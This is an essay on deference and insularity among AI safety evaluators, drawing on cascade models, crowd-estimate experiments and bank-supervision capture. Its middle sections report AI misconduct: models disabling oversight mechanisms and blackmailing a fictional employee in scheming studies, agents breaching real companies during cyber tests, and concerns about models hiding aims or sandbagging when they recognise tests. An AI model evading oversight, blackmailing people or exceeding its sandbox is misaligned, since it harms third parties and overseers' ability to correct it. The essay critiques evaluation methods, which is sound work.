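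The probability that Ana and Ben are both right is 0.7 × 0.85, or 59.5%, and the probability that they are both wrong is 0.3 × 0.65, or 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree and the process starts again with Chloe. The chance of ending in a wrong cascade is therefore 19.5 / (19.5 + 59.5), or about 25%.

If a single evaluator is wrong 30% of the time, an endless queue of evaluators who defer to earlier verdicts is barely more accurate. A majority vote among three independent evaluators would be wrong about 22% of the time, which is better than the queue. With nine, the error rate would fall to about 10%.

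The order also matters when some judges are better than others. If the first judge is known to be even slightly more accurate than the rest, the second defers to her and everyone else does the same. If the first is known to be slightly less accurate, the second relies on her own clue, which gives later judges more information. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that it may be best for the most accurate judge to go last, though they find it hard to see how that order would arise on its own. In AI evaluation, the organisation with the best reputation and the best access would publish after the others.

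Cascades break easily because they rest on the evidence of one or two people, however many have joined since. A single public result can break one, even if it is slightly less reliable than one person's private clue. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when private clues are right 75% of the time, the chance of being in the correct cascade by the thousandth person is 81% with no public information, 86% with an average of one public result along the way, and 98% with an average of ten. One published test by someone outside the cascade can therefore be worth more than many further endorsements.

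Unlike the people in this model, evaluators usually publish their reasons along with their verdicts. If each person in the queue could see all the earlier clues, contrary ones would accumulate and eventually change the group's answer. Redaction makes evaluation more like the model. An evaluator who relied on METR's redacted November report on Anthropic, for instance, would be relying largely on its verdict. The model also allows only two answers, and the next evaluator can learn far more from an estimate of 60% than from a "pass". Bikhchandani and colleagues cite another economist's proof that people who can choose from a continuous range of answers generally converge on the right one.

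### An experiment on social influence

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested what happens when people see each other's answers. They recruited 144 students at ETH Zurich and ran 12 sessions of 12 students. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six factual questions, such as the length of the Swiss–Italian border and the number of murders recorded in Switzerland in 2006. They gave five estimates in a row for each question. They earned money for every estimate within 40% of the truth, with more for closer ones, but nothing for agreeing with each other.

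Between rounds, the students learned nothing about the others' answers on two questions, saw the group's average on two more, and saw everyone's estimates on the last two. Lorenz and colleagues rotated the questions between these conditions, so each condition covered all six questions and 24 sets of answers.

A few students guessed enormous numbers, so the ordinary average was poor. The true number of murders was 198 and the average first guess was 838. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which reduces the pull of very large numbers and came to 174. They analysed the results with an identity that holds for any set of estimates when errors are squared:

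error of the group's average = average error of its members − diversity of their estimates

When students could see other people's answers, their estimates became much less diverse, while the error of the group's average hardly changed. According to the identity, the average student must then have become more accurate, so each student was right to look at the others' answers, even though doing so added almost nothing to the group's accuracy.

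The exchange also made the group a worse guide for anyone consulting it. Lorenz and colleagues scored each group from 0 to 6 by how close the truth was to the middle of its estimates, with 0 meaning the truth fell outside their range. Groups that had seen others' answers scored about one point lower than groups that hadn't. Their members were also more confident than students who had seen nothing. An official who asked such a group for advice would find a dozen people who agreed closely and felt surer than before, even though the right answer was near the edge of their range or outside it.

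The experiment is an imperfect guide to evaluators. The students could not explain their answers to each other, which is most of what evaluators do when they talk. The effects were also smaller on easier questions. The groups that never saw other people's estimates gave more varied answers from the first round, perhaps because students who expected an audience guessed more cautiously. Seeing those estimates therefore did not cause all of the gap in diversity. On the other hand, Lorenz and colleagues left out authority, persuasion and group pressure, all of which evaluators face.

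Independence also helped these students less than the phrase "wisdom of crowds" suggests. The geometric mean of their first guesses was too low on all six questions, and 54% too low for the border. Keeping the students apart would not have corrected an error that most of them made from the start.

Influence is not always harmful. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) describes a mathematical model that reproduces the results of an earlier experiment. In the model, whether influence helps depends on how varied and how accurate the group is to begin with.

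Duede and Evans (2024) argue in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* that scientists face a similar problem: as they come to share data, methods and collaborators, they grow more certain of their results while the results become less likely to replicate. Scientists in one field are a much closer comparison to AI evaluators than students guessing at crime figures. Duede and Evans also point out that the same closeness builds the understanding and trust that scientific progress requires.

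### Whether evaluators should talk to each other less

The idea that evaluators should keep their results to themselves for longer is appealing, and its best-known support is the philosopher Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, first published in 2007. The paper uses a computer simulation of researchers who learn from their own results and their neighbours'.

A hypothetical group of doctors has an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. They know the old drug's success rate, but not whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor gives a thousand patients the drug she currently thinks is better, then updates her opinion based on her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. The doctors learn only from results with the new drug, so if they all give up on it,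 they stop learning.

When every doctor hears from every other, a run of unlucky results with the new drug can lead them all to abandon it at once. In a ring, where each doctor hears only from the two beside her, some are likely to miss the bad results and keep using the drug until its advantage shows. Zollman simulated groups of three to ten and found that sparsely connected groups took longer to settle but more often settled on the better drug.

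Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulation under a much wider range of assumptions, at least 10,000 times for each. With ten doctors and a new drug that worked 51% of the time, the ring's advantage was under 2%. At 52.5% it vanished. The advantage was larger when doctors treated fewer patients per round and smaller when there were more doctors. With a hundred doctors and the original 50.1% drug, the ring always found the better drug and the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time, but the ring needed 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

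So limiting communication helps only when the group is small, the data come in small batches and the options are hard to tell apart. AI evaluation may well meet those conditions. Perhaps a dozen organisations do it, they often get only days or weeks with a model, and some of the behaviour they look for is rare. Evaluators who all accept an early finding that models don't behave in some dangerous way may also stop testing for it, which is the equivalent of giving up on the new drug.

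But Rosenstock and colleagues point out that there are better ways to get the same protection. Some researchers can keep testing an unpopular theory, and the field can require a minimum amount of data before treating a question as closed. Both let everyone use all the available results. In their preprint, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) called reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation". The published article is more cautious, mainly because nobody knows which real communities resemble which model.

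Evaluators have another reason to stay in touch with one another. Rosenstock and colleagues cite simulations by Holman and Bruner in which some participants want only to sway the others, not to find the truth. In those simulations, well-connected groups do better. A developer has an interest in what its evaluators conclude, and an evaluator with no contact with her peers would have little besides the developer's account to rely on.

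Reducing pressure to agree is a better approach than changing how data flows. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) describes a related model in which scientists prefer, other things being equal, to act as their neighbours do. That preference generally made it harder for the community to reach an accurate consensus, and in some cases split it into lasting camps.

### The case for deference

Evaluators can't check everything themselves. One METR employee spent three weeks examining Anthropic's agent-monitoring systems, and if every evaluator who wanted to cite the findings had to repeat that work, they would have little time for new work. Deferring also makes sense when someone else knows more. A computer security specialist who disagrees with a virologist about a virus should usually assume the virologist is right.

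In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) distinguishes between treating an adviser as a peer, whose conclusions you give the same weight as your own, and treating her as a guru, to whom you defer completely. Even when you defer completely, you should believe what you expect she would believe if she also had your extra evidence. A security specialist who has noticed something odd in the logs of a biology test can still defer to the virologist, but should tell her about the logs first.

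A layperson can sometimes have good reason to defer too. Goldman suggests watching experts argue. If one expert answers every objection and her opponent never answers hers, she probably knows more, even if the listener can't follow the details. He warns that a polished speaker can give the same impression without knowing more.

Spot checks make deference safer with modest effort. Suppose an evaluator relies on a report with 100 results, ten of which are wrong. If she picks ten at random and repeats them carefully, she has about a two in three chance of finding at least one error. Her endorsement is then some evidence that the report is good, because she is less likely to endorse a bad report than a good one.

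In the cascade model, deference does harm by hiding evidence. Chloe was right to believe Ana and Ben, but she announced only her belief and not her test result, so Dev and everyone after him could not use it. She could have believed her colleagues and still reported that her own test disagreed with theirs. Evaluators can still defer to people who know more, provided they also record what they found or thought before deferring.

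### Recording judgements before discussion

Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that a group may do better if nobody sees the early decisions until a set number of people have made theirs. Lorenz and colleagues also stress the value of collecting estimates before people influence each other, although they doubt that a society with opinion polls and mass media can manage it. A panel of four or five evaluators is much easier to organise than a society. It could work like this:

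1. Someone outside the panel writes down the question and asks for a probability where possible. "How likely is this model to disable its monitor unnoticed at least once in 100 attempts?" will produce more useful answers than "Is the monitor adequate?"
2. Each evaluator works alone and records a judgement with her reasons. She also lists which results she checked herself and which she took from somebody else.
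3. She sends the dated record to a person who keeps it sealed until everyone has finished. The developer doesn't see it early either.
4. The evaluators read all the records at the same time and then discuss them, with the most senior or best-known person speaking last.
5. Each evaluator records a second judgement and explains what changed her mind. The panel publishes both rounds and marks any redactions.

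Suppose four evaluators put the chance of a failure at 10%, 15%, 20% and 40% in the first round, and all say 15% in the second. A reader who saw only the second round would think they strongly agreed. Seeing both rounds lets the reader look up why the evaluator who said 40% came down. If that evaluator had misread a log, the agreement is reassuring. If the evaluator writes only that the others seemed confident, the reader should go back to the first-round figures.

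This keeps the main benefit of deference, since an evaluator who knows little about a subject can adopt the specialist's answer in the second round and say that she has done so. It would also support the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that embedded organisations report where their conclusions differ, because an organisation that dropped a disagreement under pressure would have to explain the change in writing.

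The procedure costs more than hiring one evaluator, and it does nothing about influences that come before the first round, such as a shared training programme, shared testing software or data that the developer selected. Reducing those influences requires evaluators with different backgrounds and their own tools. The sealed records would still help to measure the problem. As the true answers to old questions emerge, anyone could compare the first-round errors and estimate ρ for a particular group of evaluators. Final reports are much less useful for this because discussion has already made the judgements more alike.

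## Checking who finds the errors in AI evaluations

A group's corrections are evidence of who checks its work. If outsiders keep finding mistakes that colleagues missed, the colleagues are probably deferring to one another. If authors find nearly all the mistakes themselves, either they are unusually careful or nobody else is able to look. It therefore helps to know what each error was, how long it stood, who found it and how the authors responded. Who found it is often the hardest to establish, because an author who announces a correction may have learned of the error from a reader's email.

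### Scheming research and the signing apes

One of the sharpest criticisms of safety evaluations came from twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, which runs such evaluations. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

The ape research began well. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe like a child, and she learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which suggested that she could combine words to describe something new. But researchers in the field mostly recorded the most impressive moments and didn't work out how often such moments would happen by chance.

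Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, at first believed that apes could learn language, and hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for him in the African jungle. Unlike other ape-language researchers, he documented every interaction between Nim and the trainers and analysed the signs statistically. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's most famous "sentence", 16 signs long, was a repeated demand for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funders abandoned the field.

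Summerfield and colleagues saw similar habits in papers on scheming, including a reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions and loose talk of what models want. In a study that Apollo Research published in December 2024, researchers told models to achieve a goal at all costs and then let them discover that their developers wanted something else. Some models took unethical steps to protect the original goal, such as disabling an oversight mechanism, and Apollo called this scheming. Without a control condition, it is hard to tell a scheming model from one that is following an emphatic instruction. Summerfield and colleagues want better methods because they take the danger of scheming seriously.

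By then, Apollo's paper had been out for seven months, and an Anthropic experiment in which models blackmailed a fictional employee had been out for about two. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, several researchers defended their work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research felt the critics had grouped his study with weaker ones, although they had credited it with a strong control condition. Sören Mindermann, who co-wrote the blackmail study, said the criticisms apply only in some cases, but he also wished machine learning researchers had more training in experimental design. Aengus Lynch, its lead author, said the team had set out to build a shocking demonstration. Whenever a model found a harmless way out, they changed the scenario to remove it.

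Lynch's account supports both sides. The experiment usefully shows that a model can blackmail someone when it has few other options. It doesn't show how often a model would do so in ordinary use, and much of the press coverage omitted that limitation.

The institute's researchers test the same models as the people they criticised, so they are not outsiders in the usual sense. But their team includes cognitive and social scientists, who learn early in their training to ask what a control group would have done. Terrace was also an insider, and he found the problem because he kept better records. A new method may expose an error that a new person using the old method would miss.

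These weaknesses also appear outside the safety community. Harry Mayne, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, and colleagues at Oxford and the institute reviewed 445 AI evaluations from many fields. According to Transformer, they found that papers often failed to define what they were measuring and claimed more than their evidence supported. If most of machine learning has the same faults, insularity among safety evaluators can't fully explain them.

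### Mistakes in benchmarks

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In June 2026 Epoch released a new version that, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The earliest problems dated from November 2024 and the hardest from July 2025, so some errors could have gone uncorrected for 19 months. Epoch sensibly keeps most of the problems secret so that models can't train on them, but this also means that few outsiders could have noticed a wrong answer.

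Anyone could read the problems in SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in public software. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after software developers had screened the problems for defects. In February 2026, after 18 months of heavy use, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems. It found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions, a kind of defect the developers had screened for, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and it said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

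In this case a benchmark author, OpenAI, found and admitted its own error. But OpenAI also develops models, and the benchmark had been marking some of their correct answers wrong. In 2026 OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder test that the data company Scale AI built. OpenAI had not written that test, but it still had a stake in the scores.

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. *METR Time Horizons* describes a revised version, published in January 2026, that added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. In March, after the January figures had stood for one to two months, METR issued a further fix that lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, which it explained in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The estimate for Claude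 Opus 4.6, for example, fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

The error was small compared with the uncertainty METR had already disclosed. Its earlier estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The Decoder also complained that the test used too few samples, and linked to a detailed critique by Shashwat Goel. METR's longer tasks came soon afterwards, perhaps in response to such criticism, though they may already have been in preparation. Readers could find weaknesses in the test because METR had published so much about it.

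The March correction made METR's most famous chart slightly less dramatic. The direction of a correction is worth recording along with its size, because a group that corrected only the errors that had weakened its case would look less honest after each correction.

### Cyber tests that reached real companies

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests of hacking ability that were supposed to involve only simulated targets. The incidents went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so at least one had gone undisclosed for about three months. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September. Irregular, the specialist Anthropic had hired, had misconfigured the tests. Its misconfigurations were also behind incidents at Meta and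 OpenAI, so hiring the same specialist had given all three developers the same weak point.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also drew criticism. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, who said that the company wrote to Congress blaming the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. A misconfiguration can explain how a model reached a real company's systems, but it doesn't settle whether the model should have noticed and stopped.

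The clearest case of an outsider finding a problem first came when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face had no role in the evaluation and noticed the break-in because it was the victim. It announced the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026).

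### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR lists five reviews of them between October 2025 and November 2026. It agreed every time that the risk was low but objected to parts of the reasoning, sometimes strongly.

| METR's review | Subject | View of the conclusion | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
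| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed | The models might conceal bad aims without writing them down |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed | Models that recognise a test may weaken the results |
| May 2026 | Research automated by Opus 4.6 | Agreed, but because of other evidence | A staff survey could not support the conclusion |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Agreed | Questions about the method |
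| November 2026 | Research automated by models up to mid-July 2026 | Agreed that the risk was low | Anthropic may already have crossed its own warning threshold |

METR graded its objections in two of the reviews. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the main conclusion. A significant issue adds real doubt about a claim but does not overturn the conclusion, and a critical issue would probably affect the conclusion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists three significant issues, nine minor ones and no critical ones. An earlier draft had six significant and 17 minor issues. Anthropic revised its report to address many of them, so the published count is lower than the number of objections METR raised.

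One exchange from that review is good evidence against deference. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure may teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning while still acting on them. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

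METR could not check everything so closely. It wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with what individual employees believed, but had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. It also could not directly verify some of Anthropic's figures on computing power. A few METR staff had commented informally on earlier drafts of the risk report, so METR was partly reviewing a text they had helped to shape.

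METR's harshest comments on Anthropic's evidence came in May 2026. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if everyone had chosen it, readers could not have told whether the staff put the chance at 1% or 49%.

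Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. Five had at first given a different answer, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify what they meant, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says METR removed its objection to this claim from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. The original review listed five significant and four minor issues, and the update listed four significant and three minor ones.

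METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests supported the conclusion and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating research since its release. METR had made a similar argument in March, saying that weeks of public use without a major incident had raised its confidence. Evidence from public use is reasonable, but it didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. An evaluator deciding beforehand whether to approve the release, using the same report, might have had to refuse.

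Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as "relatively lightweight". Mowshowitz summarises it as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low. The review adds less to the record than those for which METR could ask its own questions and see other documents.

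Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Before reaching it, the company plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development more thoroughly, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.) Anthropic said in August that it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. METR disagreed in November, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that they had. METR also said that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

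METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes the finding less likely to be an opinion they picked up from friends. But Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, so by November METR was disagreeing more with the company's August position than with its latest one.

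Anthropic did not contest the findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who had said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, also promised a report on how well the company is complying with its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

METR doesn't seem to have simply accepted whatever the developer told it in these reviews. But it agreed all five times that the risk was low, which is what you would expect from a good reviewer if the models were fairly safe, and from a deferential reviewer however safe they were. METR wrote all five reviews, so they can't show what a reviewer with different training would have noticed.

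### Why known errors are a biased sample

Authors and developers announced most of these corrections. Except for Hugging Face and critics such as Goel, people with no connection to the evaluators or developers played a small part. This pattern is consistent with both a field that corrects itself well and one that outsiders can't easily check. The known errors aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because some kinds of error are much easier to find than others.

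Part of the bias comes from which problems people check. OpenAI chose the 138 SWE-bench problems because models often failed them. The audit was therefore far more likely to find tests that made models look worse by rejecting correct solutions than tests that made them look better by accepting wrong ones, since models would usually pass the second kind.

Errors also differ in how much trouble they cause. A break-in at a real company leaves an angry victim, while an evaluation that overlooks a dangerous ability may have no visible effect until somebody uses that ability. Such oversights matter most in safety work, and they are probably the rarest errors in the record.

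Confidentiality hides other errors. METR's November report ran to about 100 pages before Anthropic's redactions. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion would be useful. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. The public will learn of any misreading only if METR or Anthropic notices it and chooses to disclose it.

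In the Axios article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers say they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Shorter tests probably contain more mistakes, and they leave less time to find them, so there could be fewer corrections even though there are more errors.

Critics inside the field may also hold back. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, used the ape-language paper to argue that scheming evaluations had effectively been designed to grab headlines. Researchers who expect opponents to use their criticism this way have a reason to raise it privately, which keeps any resulting corrections out of the record.

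For these reasons, a long list of corrections may be a better sign than a short one. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems. On a simple count, an organisation that discloses a stolen key looks worse than one that had the same problem and did not disclose it. It is fairer to compare the number of corrections with the amount of checking, such as how many of an evaluator's results anyone has tried to reproduce.

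### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Capture–recapture can estimate how many flaws two reviewers have both missed. Ecologists use the method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose Priya and Tom review the same evaluation separately. Priya finds 20 flaws, Tom finds 15, and 10 flaws are on both lists. Tom's list works as a test of Priya, who found 10 of his 15 flaws, or two thirds. If she also found two thirds of all the flaws, her 20 are two thirds of 30. In general, when the reviewers find *a* and *b* flaws and have *m* in common, the estimated total is

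N = (a × b) / m = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together they found 25 different flaws (20 + 15 − 10), so about five remain unseen. With numbers this small the estimate is rough. Its standard error is about four, so the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to about 38.

The calculation assumes that Tom is no more likely to find a flaw if Priya found it. Now suppose that they each find as many flaws as before, but they trained together, use the same checklist and both find the same 14 flaws. The estimate falls to (20 × 15) / 14, or about 21. They have found 21 different flaws between them, so they seem to have found nearly all of them. But if the evaluation really has 30 flaws, nine remain, and the estimate is too low because their similar thinking led them to many of the same flaws.

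Reviewers who have never met can get a milder version of the same result, because some flaws are easier to see than others. Suppose 12 of the 30 flaws are obvious and 18 are subtle, and each reviewer finds all the obvious ones and a random third of the subtle ones, or 18 in total. On average they will have 14 in common, so the estimate will be (18 × 18) / 14, or about 23. Together they have found 22, so the estimate implies that about one flaw remains when there are eight. It is therefore safer to treat the estimate as a minimum, unless the reviewers divide the work. If one reads the statistics and the other the computer code, they will find few of the same flaws even if together they find nearly all of them, and the estimate may be too high.

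Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report came close to a real test. Both METR and Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed it. But Anthropic gave METR a draft of the internal review shortly after METR began, so METR could have picked up flaws from it, and the overlap between the two reviews can't be used to estimate how many flaws both missed. METR had good reason to want the draft, but Anthropic could have shared it a few weeks later, after both teams had finalized their own lists of flaws.

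An evaluator can test directly for insularity by using the method twice, first with two colleagues and then with one of those colleagues and an outsider. Suppose Priya and Tom find 14 of the same flaws, but Priya has only eight in common with a software tester from another industry, who finds 15 in total, as Tom did. The estimated number of flaws rises from about 21 to 37.5, which suggests that Priya and Tom were missing the same ones. Someone first has to confirm that every item on the lists is a real flaw, because an outsider who misunderstands the evaluation will report problems that don't exist. Nobody else will have listed those problems, so each one will raise the estimate.

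## How other specialist communities came to defer

Other professions have struggled with deference for much longer than AI evaluators. The records of bank supervision are unusually frank and include secret recordings of examiners at work. Scientific journals and funding bodies keep enough data to measure how much a reviewer's closeness to an author or applicant changes the reviewer's judgement.

### The Beim report

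The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, or New York Fed, supervises some of the largest American banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a Columbia University finance professor and former banker, to find out why it had failed to see the financial crisis coming. Beim could question anyone, and eight senior staff helped him. Their report was meant to stay secret, so they saw no reason to hold back.

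Beim interviewed dozens of employees. According to ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, he found that examiners feared making mistakes or contradicting their bosses. Their findings had to pass layers of vetting and win a consensus, which weakened many of them. Some examiners complained that the "relationship managers" stationed inside the banks controlled everyone else's access and deferred too much to the banks' executives. One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to remove that remark, and he refused.

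Beim said that New York Fed staff gave lengthy presentations on the risks building up before the crisis, but that no meeting ended with a decision to act on them. This is a reason to ask what happens to an evaluator's finding after the first draft, as well as whether she noticed the problem.

Beim recommended hiring experts who would speak up, even if some turned out to be disruptive, and rating employees on their "willingness to contradict me". Dudley thanked him for the report and, Beim says, never mentioned it to him again. Almost nobody noticed when a commission investigating the crisis made the report public in 2011, along with hundreds of other documents.

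Beim held his interviews after the crisis, when everyone knew which warnings had mattered and junior staff had good reason to blame senior staff. The interviews are better evidence of what it felt like to work there than of how much deference contributed to the crisis.

### The Segarra recordings

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience of helping banks follow regulations, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 as one of a new group of expert examiners. The Fed placed her inside Goldman Sachs. She was worried by what she saw, so she bought a tiny recorder and taped about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. Michael Silva, who led the Fed's team at Goldman, fired her after less than seven months. Silva had helped Beim with his report, so he knew about the problems it described.

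Some of the recordings concern a deal in January 2012 between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander, which was under pressure to hold more capital. Goldman took some of Santander's shares in its Brazilian subsidiary and agreed to return them a few years later, which reduced the capital Santander needed. Silva said Goldman's fee was $40 million. He called the deal "legal but shady" and wanted to keep Goldman nervous about it.

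Segarra then found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to get a "no objection" from the New York Fed. When the examiners met Goldman, an executive said the clause was only for the firm's own benefit, and the examiners moved on. Afterwards one examiner worried that they were pushing too hard and might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals, even though banks have to give the New York Fed any information it requests.

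The dispute that led to Segarra's dismissal was about conflicts of interest. She concluded that Goldman had no policy that met the Fed's guidance, which asks for one covering the whole bank. Examiners with the same job at other banks agreed with her. Then a colleague pointed out that Goldman's code of conduct had a section on conflicts, and in a 40-minute meeting Silva pressed her to change her conclusion. Segarra refused, but said she would accept being overruled once she had submitted her findings. A week later Silva told her that the Fed had lost confidence in her ability not to substitute her own judgement for everyone else's.

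Silva had a point about the wording. Many readers would take "no policy" to mean that nothing existed in writing, and he suggested saying instead that Goldman had the basic pieces of a policy but needed to improve it dramatically. However, two compliance experts told ProPublica that the code did not meet the Fed's guidance. More worryingly, Silva wanted the examiner's finding changed before she submitted it, which might have kept her disagreement out of the official record.

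In a public statement, the New York Fed (2014) rejected the allegations. It said it had dismissed Segarra solely for her performance, that she had no previous experience as an examiner, and that she had demanded $7 million to settle her complaint. A judge had already dismissed her lawsuit without ruling on whether her claims were true. The Fed also said it had used Beim's recommendations in reforms that began in 2011, including bigger specialist teams. It described its multi-step review of examiners' conclusions as "checks and balances", although Beim had found that layers of vetting weakened findings. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the same review can remove both mistakes and unwelcome conclusions.

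Senators questioned Dudley about the tapes in November 2014. He told them he did not accept that the recordings showed the Fed working incorrectly (Legal News, 2014). He also promised to improve supervision and acknowledged the risk of becoming too cosy with large banks, according to *Fed says it needs to review its bank review process, yet again* (Gandel, 2014).

The recordings come from one side of an employment dispute and cover a small part of Segarra's time at Goldman. ProPublica contacted four of the colleagues she had clashed with, but only one replied, and declined to comment. Still, the tapes match Beim's report in some specific ways. For instance, Segarra's manager told her that she used the word "definitely" too often and should have a consensus behind her before using it. Beim had warned that building a consensus whittled findings down.

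### Bank examiners and AI evaluators

An evaluator doing an embedded assessment is in a similar position to Segarra's. The evaluator sees the same people every day and relies on them to tell her where to look. She has more reason than the examiners at Goldman did to worry that tough questions will make the company less open, because an AI developer can usually end the arrangement.

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few powerful companies, which exposes it to industry and ideological capture. All four belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so they have some stake in the question. They describe new laws that will change this situation somewhat. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent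 audits from 2028. California has set up a way to approve verification organisations but does not require developers to use them.

Legal powers would help evaluators, but the New York Fed had them and at least one of its examiners still worried about pushing Goldman too hard. The Fed also had a dedicated team of 12 to 40 people for each of the largest firms, while METR names 32 technical and operations staff for all the developers it works with. An evaluator with so few staff has little time to check a developer's figures, and so has more reason to accept them unchecked.

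Openness is one clear advantage of AI evaluation over bank supervision. Most of what bank examiners learn is confidential by law, whereas METR publishes its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, including its objections. The field is also so young that nobody has spent twenty years examining the same developer, but that offers little protection if the supervisor who spoke to Beim was right that capture could set in within three weeks.

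### Cultural capture

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) describes how an industry can get favourable decisions because its regulators have come to share its unstated assumptions about the world. Kwak calls this "cultural capture" and says it works through shared identity, status and relationships.

Identity matters because people tend to trust members of their own group, even when the group is arbitrary. In one study, Swiss army officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than those of other platoons, although the army had assigned them at random. Kwak also tells a story from 2010, when staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person said, and explained that they worked for the bank's regulator.

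An AI evaluator is less likely to think of herself as the developer's employee, but she may well see herself and the developer's safety staff as members of the same small group trying to prevent a catastrophe. That could make her trust them as much as sharing an employer would.

Status makes people more willing to adopt someone's views, even on subjects unrelated to that status. Kwak cites a society in which people listen more to great turtle hunters on public affairs. In an experiment, players of a bargaining game offered more money to people labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random. Before the financial crisis, bankers had wealth, glamour and the support of several Nobel laureates in economics. Developers' researchers also have high status, and they usually know more than an evaluator about their own models. It makes sense to defer to them on how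 a model was trained, but much less on whether the company is taking acceptable risks with it.

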